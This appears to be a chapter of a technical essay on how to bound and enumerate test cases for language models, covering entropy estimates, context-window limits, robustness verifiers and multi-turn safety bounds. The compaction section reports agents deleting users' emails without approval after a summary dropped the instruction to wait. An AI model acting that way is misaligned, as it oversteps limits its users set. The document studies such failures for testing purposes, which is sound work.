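Symmetry breaking lets Alloy skip cases that differ only in how the objects are labelled. If tokens were interchangeable, it would greatly reduce the number of prompts to check, because only the pattern of repetition in a prompt would matter. There would be two kinds of two-token prompt, one with the same token twice and one with two different tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the 10^20 possible four-token prompts would fall into 15 kinds. The 10^100 possible twenty-token prompts would fall into about 5 × 10^13.

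Tokens are not interchangeable in meaning, as the swap of salt and arsenic in a recipe showed, or in the network's computation. The first step replaces each token with its own list of learned numbers, and every later step works on those numbers. Training adjusts each token's list separately, so even two synonyms start with different numbers. An exact symmetry between tokens would require that swapping two of them in the prompt only swapped them in the reply, and ordinary training does not enforce this.

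A model may well treat two first names almost alike in most prompts, but a tester has to run both to establish that, so the similarity can't justify running only one. Alloy can skip cases that differ only by swapping node 1 and node 2 because nothing in a design distinguishes the two in advance.

### Short messages after long instructions

A chatbot rarely reads a user's message on its own. The operator's standing instructions usually come first, sometimes followed by documents or earlier messages. Suppose these take up 5,000 tokens and the user adds one more. The one-token scope then covers 100,000 inputs, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each is 5,001 tokens long, and they differ only in the last token. They are a tiny fraction of the 10^25,005 possible inputs of that length.

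The effect of a short message depends on the text before it: "Yes" can agree with a remark about the weather or approve a payment. A limit on message length applies only to the part of the input that varies. Suppose every one-token message is tested after a fixed 5,000-token prompt, and none leads to a particular failure. The result would hold only for that exact prompt, not for a version with one sentence of the instructions reworded.

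The long beginning adds fairly little computation, because the software can process it once and reuse the results for every message. An operator could therefore repeat the one-token check whenever the instructions change.

### Does it help to keep to natural text?

Nearly all sequences of twenty tokens are gibberish, so the number of texts that people might write should be much smaller than the number of possible sequences. It can be estimated from entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next token, measured in bits. If the entropy is b bits per token, the next token is as hard to guess as a choice among 2^b equally likely options. A text of k tokens is like k such choices in a row, so there are about 2^(bk) typical texts of that length. For long texts, nearly all of the probability is on these typical ones.

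At 4 bits per token, 20 tokens give 2^80, or about 10^24, prompts. That is smaller than 10^100 by a factor of 10^76, but still 10,000 times the number of four-token prompts, which are already too many to enumerate.

The figure of 4 bits is consistent with Shannon's estimate in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the first guess was right 69% of the time. From the number of guesses each letter needed, Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter once the reader has seen about 100 letters. *LLMZip* (2023), a work on compressing text with a language model, converts bits per token to bits per character by dividing by the average number of characters per token. Reversing that conversion, at 4.5 characters per token, Shannon's range is 2.7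 to 5.9 bits per token.

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories and recorded the probability it gave to each actual next token. From these probabilities, they estimated an entropy of 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. This is an upper bound, because a better predictor would give the actual tokens higher probabilities. At 3.7 bits per token, the count for twenty tokens falls to about 2 × 10^22.

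Both figures describe text with plenty of context before it, but a small scope consists of openings, which are harder to predict. Shannon's upper bound for the first letter is 4 bits, and even after 14 letters his range is 1.2 to 2.1 bits. His bounds for the first fifteen letters add up to between 23 and 37 bits, or between about 10 million and 130 billion typical passages. Fifteen letters make about three tokens, and there are 10^15 possible three-token sequences.

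On these numbers, a budget of 10 billion prompts would cover typical passages of about 13 to 23 letters, or three to five tokens, instead of two. This estimate is rough because Shannon's bounds for short passages rest mainly on one reader and 100 samples from one book, and because the idea of a typical text works best for long texts. Using modern models doesn't remove the uncertainty. Scheibner and colleagues found that three of their four models agreed almost perfectly on long texts, but that the models disagreed considerably when given fewer than 100 characters.

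"Natural" also needs an exact definition before anyone can check every case. One option is to choose a reference model and count a text of a given length as natural if the model gives it a probability of at least one in 10 billion. The probabilities of all texts of that length add up to 1, so at most 10 billion can qualify. Software can list them by extending texts one token at a time and dropping any beginning once its probability falls below the threshold, since adding tokens can't raise it.

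The rule excludes the most unusual inputs first, such as misspellings, pasted fragments of code and strings written by an attacker. It would also tend to exclude the undertrained tokens behind many known glitches. A clean result would therefore be useful evidence about ordinary users' inputs but almost none about hostile users' inputs.

### Description length as a rival measure

The word "cat" repeated a thousand times is a long input by any token count, but a short phrase describes it completely. Twenty tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 are a short input, yet specifying them takes about 332 bits. Fewer than one in 500 such sequences has a description at least ten bits shorter than that.

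This suggests measuring an input by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, which theorists call its Kolmogorov complexity. There is one possible program of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, which makes 2^(b+1) − 1 possible programs of at most b bits. Each prints at most one input, so fewer than 2^(b+1) inputs have a program that short. A scope of 32 bits would contain fewer than 8.6 billion inputs, including some that are thousands of tokens long and that a scope measured in tokens would never reach.

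No program can compute this measure for every input. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all texts in order and print the first whose shortest description exceeds a million bits. But that second program would itself be a description of the text, and would be far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. A tester can show that an input is simple by finding a short description, but there is no general way to confirm that an input has no short description. Running every program of up to 32 bits doesn't help, because some never finish and no general method identifies them. A time limit would make the set of their outputs computable, but would add a second arbitrary bound.

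The measure also depends on the language of the descriptions. Description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one can begin with an interpreter for the other. But that amount can be thousands of bits, so the guarantee is useless at a bound of 32.

Shannon's guessing experiment shows the same dependence. He had a person guess the letters of a text and replaced each correctly guessed letter with a dash, which left 40 of the 129 letters. The shortened text contains the same information as the original, but only for a reader who has what Shannon calls an "identical twin" of the guesser. The twin would make the same guesses and could fill in each dash, while a reader without one would need a longer text.

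A language model can serve as the twin. A text with probability p under the model can be encoded in about log2(1/p) bits, so the earlier threshold of one in 10 billion corresponds to a description length limit of about 33 bits. This version of description length is computable. It can be small even for long, regular texts, since Scheibner and colleagues found that a growing share of tokens become almost certain as the context lengthens. But it still depends on the language, here the reference model, and the models' estimates differ most for short texts.

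A fixed grammar, which is a set of rules for building inputs, is another way to make the size computable. Suppose a request consists of one of three actions and one of four objects, and "then" can join requests. There are 12 requests with one part, 144 with two, and 271,452 with up to five. Building an input from the rules always finishes, so software can find the smallest construction of any input by trying constructions in order of size. The grammar also restores a strict rule for what counts as a legal input, which helped make Korat's task manageable. Message templates for agents are a simple example of such a grammar.

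Size still depends on the language, because whoever writes the grammar decides what is small. Under these rules, a thousand repetitions of one request have a thousand parts, but adding a rule for doing something a stated number of times would make them a small case. A message that the grammar cannot produce has no size, so no size bound covers it.

### Failures at a capacity limit

Some software bugs appear only when a program reaches a capacity limit. If a program mishandles a full buffer, and the buffer can hold 10,000 items, no test with a handful of items will reveal the bug. Testers can shrink the buffer's capacity to three items, so that a small test fills it and reaches the faulty code. This doesn't always work, because some programs need a minimum capacity and fail below it for reasons unrelated to the bug.

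The context window is a capacity of this kind. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how agents nearing that capacity replace the record of their work so far with a shorter summary or selection, a step known as compaction. From then on, the model receives only the shortened version.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. When the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a short scripted message such as "continue" followed. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the instruction to wait.

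A session of a few hundred tokens would never reach that point, so the obvious step is to lower the limit, which doesn't require retraining. vLLM's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, a page of launch settings for one of Alibaba's models, lists a native limit of 262,144 tokens and includes a command that caps it at 8,192. A prompt that fits under both limits goes through the same network with the same weights, so a low cap is a reasonable way to test the surrounding software, such as the code that decides when to compact.

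Shrinking the context limit is less reliable for testing what compaction does to the content. Wang and colleagues varied the length of the context and found that, on one set of agent records, summaries preserved about 90% of the users' constraints at 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, summaries by gpt-oss-120b preserved 36% with the better of two prompts. The summaries stayed about the same length, so they had to leave out much more of the longer records. A tester who shrank the limit to 10,000 tokens could still find lost constraints by repeating the test, but would badly underestimate how often the loss happens.

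It works better to split the failure into two steps, in which the agent first loses the constraint and then acts without it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compares compaction that keeps the constraints with compaction that drops them. Agents never overstepped their limits when the constraints were kept, but did so at a rate of 87% when they were dropped. Testing the second step therefore doesn't require a full context window. A tester can write a short summary that omits the constraint and see what the agent does next. The oracle must still have the original instruction, because nothing in the shortened context shows that the agent's action was forbidden. The first step has to be tested at realistic lengths.

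Lowering the cap can also leave the model too little room. A copy of the Qwen3.6 model card hosted by FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers, advises keeping at least 128,000 tokens of context "to preserve thinking capabilities". An agent that fails a hard task at 8,192 tokens may have failed because it ran out of space to reason.

The network's own limit is harder to change. The network is trained on texts up to a certain length, and how it handles later positions depends on that training. For Qwen3, the maximum in initial training was 32,768 tokens, according to documentation from Qwen, the Alibaba team behind these models. To go well beyond that, operators rescale the way the network represents positions. vLLM applies the same scaling factor to every input, so raising the limit may also affect performance on shorter texts, according to the same documentation.

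One incident shows why testers should treat the configured limit as part of the system. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a million-token context window, and users received worse replies. At the worst hour, this misrouting affected 16% of the model's requests. Anthropic's usual evaluations had missed the problem. The company doesn't explain which difference between the servers was responsible, so the larger window may not have been the cause.

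Capping the input length at launch lets a small test fill the buffer, but it doesn't help a small test find a weakness in the weights that appears only in long inputs. If a network handles position 200,000 badly because it saw few texts that long in training, a test capped at 8,192 tokens can't reach that position.

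## Can size mean distance from a known input?

A scope can also consist of an input whose right answer is already known, plus every input within a chosen distance of it, called the perturbation radius. A 20-token prompt is far too long to reach by listing every prompt from one token up, but the set of its near neighbours can be small enough to manage. Most proofs about neural networks use this kind of scope, usually for image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list.

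The property to check is normally local robustness, which means that every input in the set gets the same label as the input at the centre. This makes the oracle simple, because once a person has confirmed the central input's label, a program only has to compare the other labels with it.

### Measuring distance in images and text

To a network, an image is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that the vast majority of work on local robustness measures distance by the largest change to any one number. If the original image is x, the altered one is x′ and there are d pixels, the altered image lies within radius ε when

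max(|x1 − x′1|, ..., |xd − x′d|) ≤ ε.

Euclidean distance is the main alternative to measuring the largest single change. It squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root. The same radius allows very different changes under the two measures. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 784 pixels. If the limit on the largest change is 0.03, all of the pixels can shift by 0.03 at once, giving a Euclidean distance of 0.84. If the limit on Euclidean distance is 0.03, one pixel can shift by 0.03 only if no other pixel changes.

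The set of all points within the radius is called a ball, and it contains infinitely many points. Image files store only 256 levels of brightness, so a ball contains a finite number of images, but still too many to enumerate. At a radius of 0.03, each pixel can take between 8 and 15 values, so an MNIST ball holds between 10^708 and 10^922 images.

Both measures also work on embeddings, the lists of learned numbers that represent tokens inside a language model. But almost no point in a ball around an embedding is the embedding of a real token. A small ball may contain only the original token's embedding, in which case a proof about the ball would cover no other text that a user could type.

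Distances between texts count changes instead. The strictest measure allows only substitutions, so it compares sequences of equal length and counts the positions where they differ. Edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. A third measure allows only swaps from a list of permitted synonyms. All three can count changes in characters, words or tokens, and edits could also be counted across a whole conversation. Counts in one unit can't always be converted directly to another, because changing one character can change how the tokenizer splits the text around it, as the missing space before "Nitrome" did.

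### Counting the neighbours of a prompt

Take a prompt of n tokens and replace exactly r of them. There are C(n, r) ways to choose the positions, and each chosen position can take any of the V − 1 other tokens, so the number of new prompts is

C(n, r) × (V − 1)^r.

The table gives this count for 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. The costs are for a model with 7 billion parameters writing one 200-token reply to each prompt, at the Grok 4 rates used earlier.

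| Tokens replaced | Prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × 10^6 | about $6 |
| 2 | 1.9 × 10^12 | about $5.4 million |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^18 | about $3.2 trillion |

Using full edit distance instead of substitutions alone roughly doubles the count in the first row. Inserting a token in any of 21 places adds about 2.1 million prompts, and deleting one adds at most 20.

Running every prompt at a radius of one therefore takes little compute, even around thousands of different prompts. A radius of two takes a lot of compute for even a single prompt, and a radius of three is infeasible. Restricting replacements to lists of synonyms makes the set much smaller. If each of 20 words has four permitted alternatives, there are 3,121 versions with at most two words changed. If all the words can change at once, there are still 5^20 versions, or about 10^14.

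### How a verifier covers a ball

A verifier can't run the network on every point in a continuous ball, so it calculates bounds on the network's output over the whole ball. The simplest method passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers.

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x1 and x2, both 0.5 at the centre. With a radius of 0.1, each lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes x1 − x2 and then applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. After ReLU, the neuron's output, a, lies between 0 and 0.2.

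These limits are exact, but interval arithmetic can give loose limits when the next layer combines several neurons. Let a second neuron apply ReLU to x2 − x1, so that its output, b, also lies between 0 and 0.2. Let the final score be 0.3 − a − b, and suppose the label stays the same as long as this score is positive. Interval arithmetic puts the lowest possible score at 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, so it cannot prove that the label stays the same. But whenever a or b is above zero, the other is zero, so the true minimum is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The interval bound is too low because it treats a and b as if they could vary independently, when both depend on the same inputs.

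Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the ball into cases. When x1 is at least as large as x2, b is zero, so the score is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. In the other case, a is zero, and the score is again at least 0.1. The two cases cover the whole ball, so the proof is complete. If the limits for a case are still too loose, the verifier splits it again. It drops a case once the limits prove that every input in it gets the right label, much as a SAT solver skips settings that can't work. If it finds an input with the wrong label, it reports a counterexample.

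Each neuron whose input may be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce 2^50, or about 10^15. Tighter bounds on the neurons' outputs reduce the need to split into cases. When z is between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.1. So a is at most 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1, and b is at most 0.5(x2 − x1) + 0.1. The x1 and x2 terms cancel when these bounds are added, giving a + b ≤ 0.2, which proves the property without splitting.

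In larger networks such lines still leave gaps, which grow with depth and radius. An incomplete verifier stops there and may fail to prove a property that holds. A complete verifier keeps splitting until it proves or disproves the property, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### The sizes that verifiers work on

The leading verifiers meet in a yearly competition, whose 2026 edition is the subject of the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers set 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line limits of the kind just described with branch and bound. A selection of the benchmarks shows the range of sizes:

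| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the problems that were set, and a tool scores nothing when it runs out of time. The parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. When only five inputs vary, a tool can split their ranges into small pieces, even for a network with 68 million parameters. This is infeasible when 150,000 inputs vary. The 7-billion-parameter model in the estimates above is about 50 times the size of VGGNet16.

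For results at particular radii, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, ran α,β-CROWN on small networks from earlier rounds of the competition and matched its radii. The MNIST networks have two, four or six layers of 256 neurons:

| Layers | Radius | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 294 | 695 | 4 |
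| 2 | 0.05 | 96 | 881 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 518 | 340 | 68 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 160 | 584 | 182 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 402 | 313 | 125 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 102 | 507 | 231 |

Even with six layers, the verifier reached no answer in more than a quarter of the cases at the larger radius. On three networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it proved robustness at a radius of 0.03 in 37 of 2,404 cases. Most of the rest had counterexamples, so proofs were rare mainly because the networks were not robust, rather than because the verifier was too weak.

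Rounding slightly complicates these verdicts, because many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic while a computer rounds at every step. In earlier rounds, the judges accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to stay strictly inside the limits. They still award points for a counterexample whose output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, but it no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof.

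### LipsLev: limiting the effect of each edit

Intervals work badly for unrestricted edits to text. If any one character may change, the interval at every position has to be wide enough to include every character's embedding. The resulting box contains all texts of that length, not just those one substitution away. Intervals also can't represent insertions and deletions, because these change the number of positions. Earlier methods mostly avoided the problem by allowing only a few synonyms for each word.

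*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) proposes a solution called LipsLev, a method that limits how far a classifier's scores can move with each edit. Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance. Let the margin be the winning label's score minus a rival's score, and suppose one edit can change it by at most G. A text with margin m then keeps its label against that rival for any number of edits below m/G. With a margin of 2.3 and G = 1, two edits are safe. The certified radius is the largest number of edits that is safe against every rival.

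The limit G comes from the network's layers, one at a time:

1. An edit adds, removes or replaces one character's embedding. The greatest possible change is the size of the largest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
2. A convolutional layer slides a window along the text and applies one set of weights to each place in the window. Adding up the sizes of these sets gives the most by which the layer can magnify a change. The ReLU that follows cannot magnify it further.
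3. The last layer adds up the results over all positions and turns them into a score for each label. Its contribution depends on how much the weights for the two labels differ.

Multiplying the three numbers gives G. The guarantee is absolute and covers every text within the certified radius. Certifying a text takes one run of the network, because G depends on the network and not on the text.

With ordinary training, G is so large that the method proves nothing. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, ordinary training gave 86–89% accuracy on validation data, but the method certified no texts at one edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's limit during training, which keeps G at or below 1. Accuracy then fell to 63–67%, and the method certified 7–11% of the texts.

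It did better on AG-News, where the task is to sort news items by topic. The network, which had a single convolutional layer and read one character at a time, labelled 74.80% of the items correctly. For 38.80% of the items, the label was correct and provably stayed the same under any one-character edit. The share fell to 13.93% when any two such edits were allowed.

At one edit, it was also feasible to run every case. The largest such set for an AG-News item had 85,686 texts, and enumeration took about 29 seconds per item, compared with a hundredth of a second for LipsLev. Enumeration showed that 62.07% of the items were robust, so LipsLev missed more than a third of the robust items. At two edits, enumeration took too long. The best attack tried left 46.47% of the labels correct, so the true share of robust items is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

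LipsLev does not extend to current language models. These models are transformers, for which G is finite only if one modifies the network or restricts the inputs. They also use tokenizers, and nobody has found a suitable limit on how much one edited character can change the tokens.

### AdaptDel: voting over shortened copies

A voting method uses only the network's outputs, so it works with transformers. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes many copies of a text, deletes words from each copy at random, classifies the copies, and returns the most common label.

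The guarantee holds because replacing a word doesn't change the copies that omit it. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of deletion and an attacker replaces five words. A copy omits all five with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, so at most 41% of the votes can change. If the original label had 95% of the votes, it keeps at least 54% and still wins a two-way choice. With six replaced words, its share could drop to 48%, so the certified radius for substitutions is five.

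The same style of argument covers insertions and deletions. Because the argument doesn't depend on which word the attacker inserts, the vote covers every text with one inserted word, even though there are infinitely many such texts if a word can be any string.

AdaptDel's own contribution is to delete a larger share of the words in longer texts, which can usually spare more. With its settings for Yelp, a collection of reviews averaging 134 words, any review of at least 134 words keeps about 13 on average. Inserting a word changes a text's length and therefore its deletion rate, which makes the mathematics harder. Huang and colleagues derive limits that account for the rates before and after the insertion.

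They tested it on four classification tasks: rating reviews on a five-point scale, detecting spam, judging film reviews and identifying unreliable news. The classifier was RoBERTa, a transformer they trained on texts with deleted words. For each text, they used 1,000 shortened copies to choose the label and 4,000 more to estimate the vote shares. On the Yelp ratings, the ordinary classifier was right 69.25% of the time and the voting version 56.98%. The voting version's mean certified radius was 0.99 words, with each wrong label counted as zero. An earlier method with a fixed deletion rate was slightly more accurate, with a mean radius of 0.75 words.

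*AdaptDel* also reports that the median number of texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. Each extra edit multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly ten million, so this gain corresponds to only four or five more edited words.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the vote shares come from a sample. For each text, there is at most a 5% chance that the stated radius is too large. Over the 10,000 Yelp reviews in the test, that would allow up to 500 wrong certificates on average, though the real number may be much lower. The guarantee also applies only to the vote as a whole, so it doesn't cover RoBERTa reading the full text once on its own.

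### From labels to replies

Neither method extends to open-ended generation. Both need a short list of labels, so that answers can match exactly and votes can accumulate on one option. Two good replies to a medical question may have few sentences in common, and a vote among thousands of differently worded replies would usually have no winner. Deleting nine-tenths of the words in an instruction would also often remove the request itself.

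The next token comes from a fixed vocabulary, so one could in principle certify that a small edit to the input leaves the most likely token unchanged. For a 200-token reply, the proof would have to hold at every token. The model would then have to repeat its reply word for word after each small edit, which is far stricter than most uses need.

Certificates could have a narrower practical use in the separate filters that many chatbots use to classify prompts as allowed or forbidden. A certificate for such a filter could show that no change of one or two words gets a particular forbidden prompt through. It would not cover what the chatbot writes in answer to the prompts that pass.

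### When a change of label is not an error

Local robustness assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout the ball, but this assumption can fail even when the radius is small. One MNIST image in the study by Afzal and colleagues is labelled 0 but could also pass for a 6. The verifier reported a violation when it found a nearby image that the network classified as a 6, though a person would probably accept either label.

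To estimate how often this happens, Afzal and colleagues used a group of other classifiers as the oracle. For MNIST, they used nine and counted a label as reasonable if at least three predicted it. On the two-layer network at a radius of 0.03, this oracle ruled out 48 of the 695 counterexamples, or 6.9%. On one CIFAR-10 network, it ruled out 12 of 615, just under 2%.

The researchers also checked the same counterexamples by eye. For MNIST, 13 of the 48 that the automatic oracle had dismissed as meaningless were real errors, and 44 of those it had accepted were meaningless. That makes 79 meaningless counterexamples out of 695, or 11.4%, and the oracle had missed more than half of them. The researchers reported 12.86%, which does not match their own counts. For CIFAR-10, the corrected figure was 5.7%.

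They relax the property so that the network may give any label the group considers reasonable for the original image, and only other labels count as violations. A manual check then found that 22 of the 682 violations were meaningless. The number of images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307, so most of the network's failures were genuine.

Text makes the problem worse because one edit can reverse the meaning. Changing a single letter turns "The drug is now safe" into "The drug is not safe." Inserting "not" into an instruction should often reverse what a model does, but under local robustness the correct response would count as a failure, and a model that ignored the word would pass.

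Rewordings have the opposite problem. "Can I take these together?" and "Is combining them safe?" can mean the same thing, but they share no words and are five word edits apart. A radius large enough to include the second would also include a vast number of unrelated questions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Synonym lists preserve meaning better, but not in every sentence. "Spicy" can replace "hot" in a restaurant review but not in a weather report.

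The network also has to label the central input correctly, since it can be robust and still wrong. It can achieve robustness just by ignoring its input. In one of LipsLev's training experiments on SST-2, heavy pressure to keep G small produced a classifier with 56.2% accuracy. Its predictions were both correct and certified at one edit for 55.7% of sentences, which is the same as the accuracy from giving every sentence the same label.

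### The space between the balls

A proof about one ball doesn't cover inputs outside it. Developers would ideally want robustness around every relevant input, but Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen explain that verifiers for this global property can't handle networks as large as local verifiers can. Developers therefore check balls around a set of test images to estimate global robustness, with no guarantee for any other ball.

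Balls of radius 0.05 around the images in the MNIST test set leave wide gaps. The two closest images differ by 0.33 in at least one pixel, so even their balls are far from touching, and a newly written digit would almost certainly fall outside all of them. Covering every possible setting of the pixels would take about 10^784 balls of that size. Most of those settings look like noise, but nobody has an exact description of the ones that look like digits.

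For text, suppose a developer somehow checked every substitution of up to two tokens in a million different 20-token prompts. That would cover about 2 × 10^18 of the 10^100 possible prompts of that length. Faster verification would barely increase that share. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's verifier cut the average time for a test set from 13 hours to 5 by handling similar balls together from a middle layer of the network onwards.

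Widening the balls doesn't close the gaps either. With enough edits any text can become any other, so a growing radius would eventually reach every case. But the property being checked would stop making sense long before that. In Alloy, the same property applies at a scope of 3 and a scope of 30. Local robustness requires the centre's label everywhere, and that requirement is wrong for any ball wide enough to contain both a clear 0 and a clear 6. (Proofs that draw on the algorithm a network has learned don't need a centre.)

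There is also little evidence that a clean result at a small radius predicts one at a larger radius. On the two-layer MNIST network, α,β-CROWN proved 294 images robust at a radius of 0.03. The counts at 0.05 imply that at least 182 of those images had a counterexample within that larger radius.

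## Can size mean the number of turns or reasoning steps?

The scopes so far treat a case as one input and one reply. But chatbot users usually send several messages, and some failures develop only over several turns, so the number of turns is a natural candidate for size. It is a whole number, like the number of steps in an Alloy trace, and anyone can count the turns in a transcript.

### Conversations as trees

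If the user picks one of M possible messages each turn and the model samples one of R possible replies, one turn has M × R possible exchanges and T turns have (MR)^T possible transcripts. With three messages and two replies, there are 6 transcripts of one turn, 36 of two turns and 216 of three. If the model always gives the same reply to a given history, R is 1 and there are 27 transcripts of three turns.

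The model's replies come with probabilities, but the user may send anything, so a checker has to assume the worst choice of message. It can find the highest probability of failure that any user could cause by starting at the last turn and working backwards. Suppose a user can open with message A, which leads to a bad reply 1% of the time, or message B, which does so 2% of the time. If the first reply is acceptable, the worst follow-up leads to a bad reply 10% of the time after A and 3% of the time after B. Over two turns, the probability of failure is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10, or 10.9%, for A and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.9%, for B. A is therefore the more dangerous opening over two turns, although a one-turn test would show a higher failure rate for B.

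Several turns are affordable if the user can only choose from a short, fixed menu of messages. The table below assumes a menu of 20 messages, each 20 tokens long, and a 7-billion-parameter model that writes one fixed 200-token reply to each message. The costs use the same Grok 4 rates as before.

| Turns | Transcripts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | about 3 cents |
| 5 | 3.2 million | about $10 |
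| 7 | 1.3 billion | about $4,000 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^13 | about $33 million |

A clean result would apply only to those 20 messages in that exact wording, and adding turns never takes the check outside the menu.

Without a menu, a limit on turns restricts very little. There are 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens, so even one turn allows far too many to enumerate. If messages can have at most two tokens and each history has one fixed reply, two turns give 10^20 transcripts, as many as there are four-token prompts. If the model samples its replies, the number of possible replies multiplies this count at every turn. A usable scope needs a limit on message length as well as on turns.

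The two limits are not independent, because a conversation can be written out as one long input. At every turn, chat software joins all the messages and replies so far into a single sequence, with markers that separate the speakers, and the model continues it. With 20-token messages and 200-token replies, the input contains 900 tokens of conversation when the model starts its fifth reply. A scope of 900 tokens for the whole transcript would include this conversation, as well as others with hundreds of very short turns.

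Counting by turns does save work when replies are fixed, because the user's messages then determine the rest of the conversation. There are 10^500 ways to choose five 20-token messages, compared with 10^4500 possible sequences of 900 tokens. The extra sequences are histories containing replies that the model would never have given.

### Multiplying the risk of one turn

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that one can bound the risk of a single turn and multiply across turns, instead of going through transcripts. Let p be the lowest probability that a turn stays safe, across every safe state a conversation can be in and every message the user is allowed to send. The first turn stays safe with probability at least p. If it does, the conversation is still in a safe state, so the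 second turn also stays safe with probability at least p. Both turns therefore stay safe with probability at least p × p, and k turns with probability at least p^k.

The bound holds even if the turns aren't independent, because p is already defined for the worst safe state. But it falls quickly. With p = 0.95, it is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. Guaranteeing a 90% chance of staying safe would require p to be about 0.995 for 20 turns and 0.998 for 50.

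The argument works like a proof by induction, in which checking one step from every safe state covers conversations of any length. But some safe states are reached only in long conversations, so a value of p measured on opening messages doesn't support the bound. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *TRACE* that two models can score identically on a safety-training objective built from single prompts, even though one is unsafe at every turn of a conversation and the other at none. They also show that if each turn carries at least a 1% risk of failure, the chance of any failure is at least 9.5% over 10 turns and 39% over 50.

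Liu and colleagues describe a system with no memory, in which each turn is safe with probability p regardless of earlier turns. The probability that all k turns are safe is then exactly p^k, so no general argument can improve on that figure. They therefore add two assumptions about how conversations behave.

One assumption is that conversations fall into groups of similar states, called modes, and seldom move between them. A turn that stays within its mode can then be more likely to be safe than a turn that moves. In the paper's example, 17 of 20 turns stay in their mode and are safe with probability 0.98, while three turns move and are safe with probability 0.7. This gives a bound of 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 0.24. The paper compares this with a simple bound of 0.9^20, or about 0.12, which uses the worst turn's probability for every turn. The whole gain depends on the limit of three moves.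 If moves are that risky, the worst turn is safe with probability 0.7 at most, so the simple bound is at most 0.7^20, or less than 0.001. A user who could force a move at every turn would lower the improved bound to the same value.

The other assumption, safety persistence, concerns the margin, which is the distance from the conversation's current state to the nearest unsafe one. It requires that, with probability at least β, a turn stays safe and keeps a fixed share of the margin. The probability of staying safe over k turns is then at least β^k. Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement whenever β is greater than p, but under their definitions β can't exceed p. Both have to hold in the worst case, and a turn can't be more likely to stay safe and keep the margin than to stay safe. So β^k is at most p^k.

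Their final formula combines the two assumptions and has a similar problem. Multiplied out, it equals the formula for modes times an extra factor of β for every move, so it can't give a higher value than modes alone. Yet for Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat at five turns, they report 0.36 for the combined formula and 0.34 for modes alone, and the combined figure is also higher at 10, 15 and 20 turns. Separate estimates of the inputs might explain such small gaps.

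### What "certified" means here

Liu and colleagues tested six models at 5 and 10 turns, and also tested LLaMA-2 at 15 and 20 turns. Each user message could differ from a reference message by up to five character edits. For every setting, they ran 100 trial conversations and counted how many stayed safe throughout. The table gives the counts from the harder of two sets of trials.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Observed, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Observed, 10 turns |
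|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 78% | 0.32 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 74% | 0.28 | 58% |
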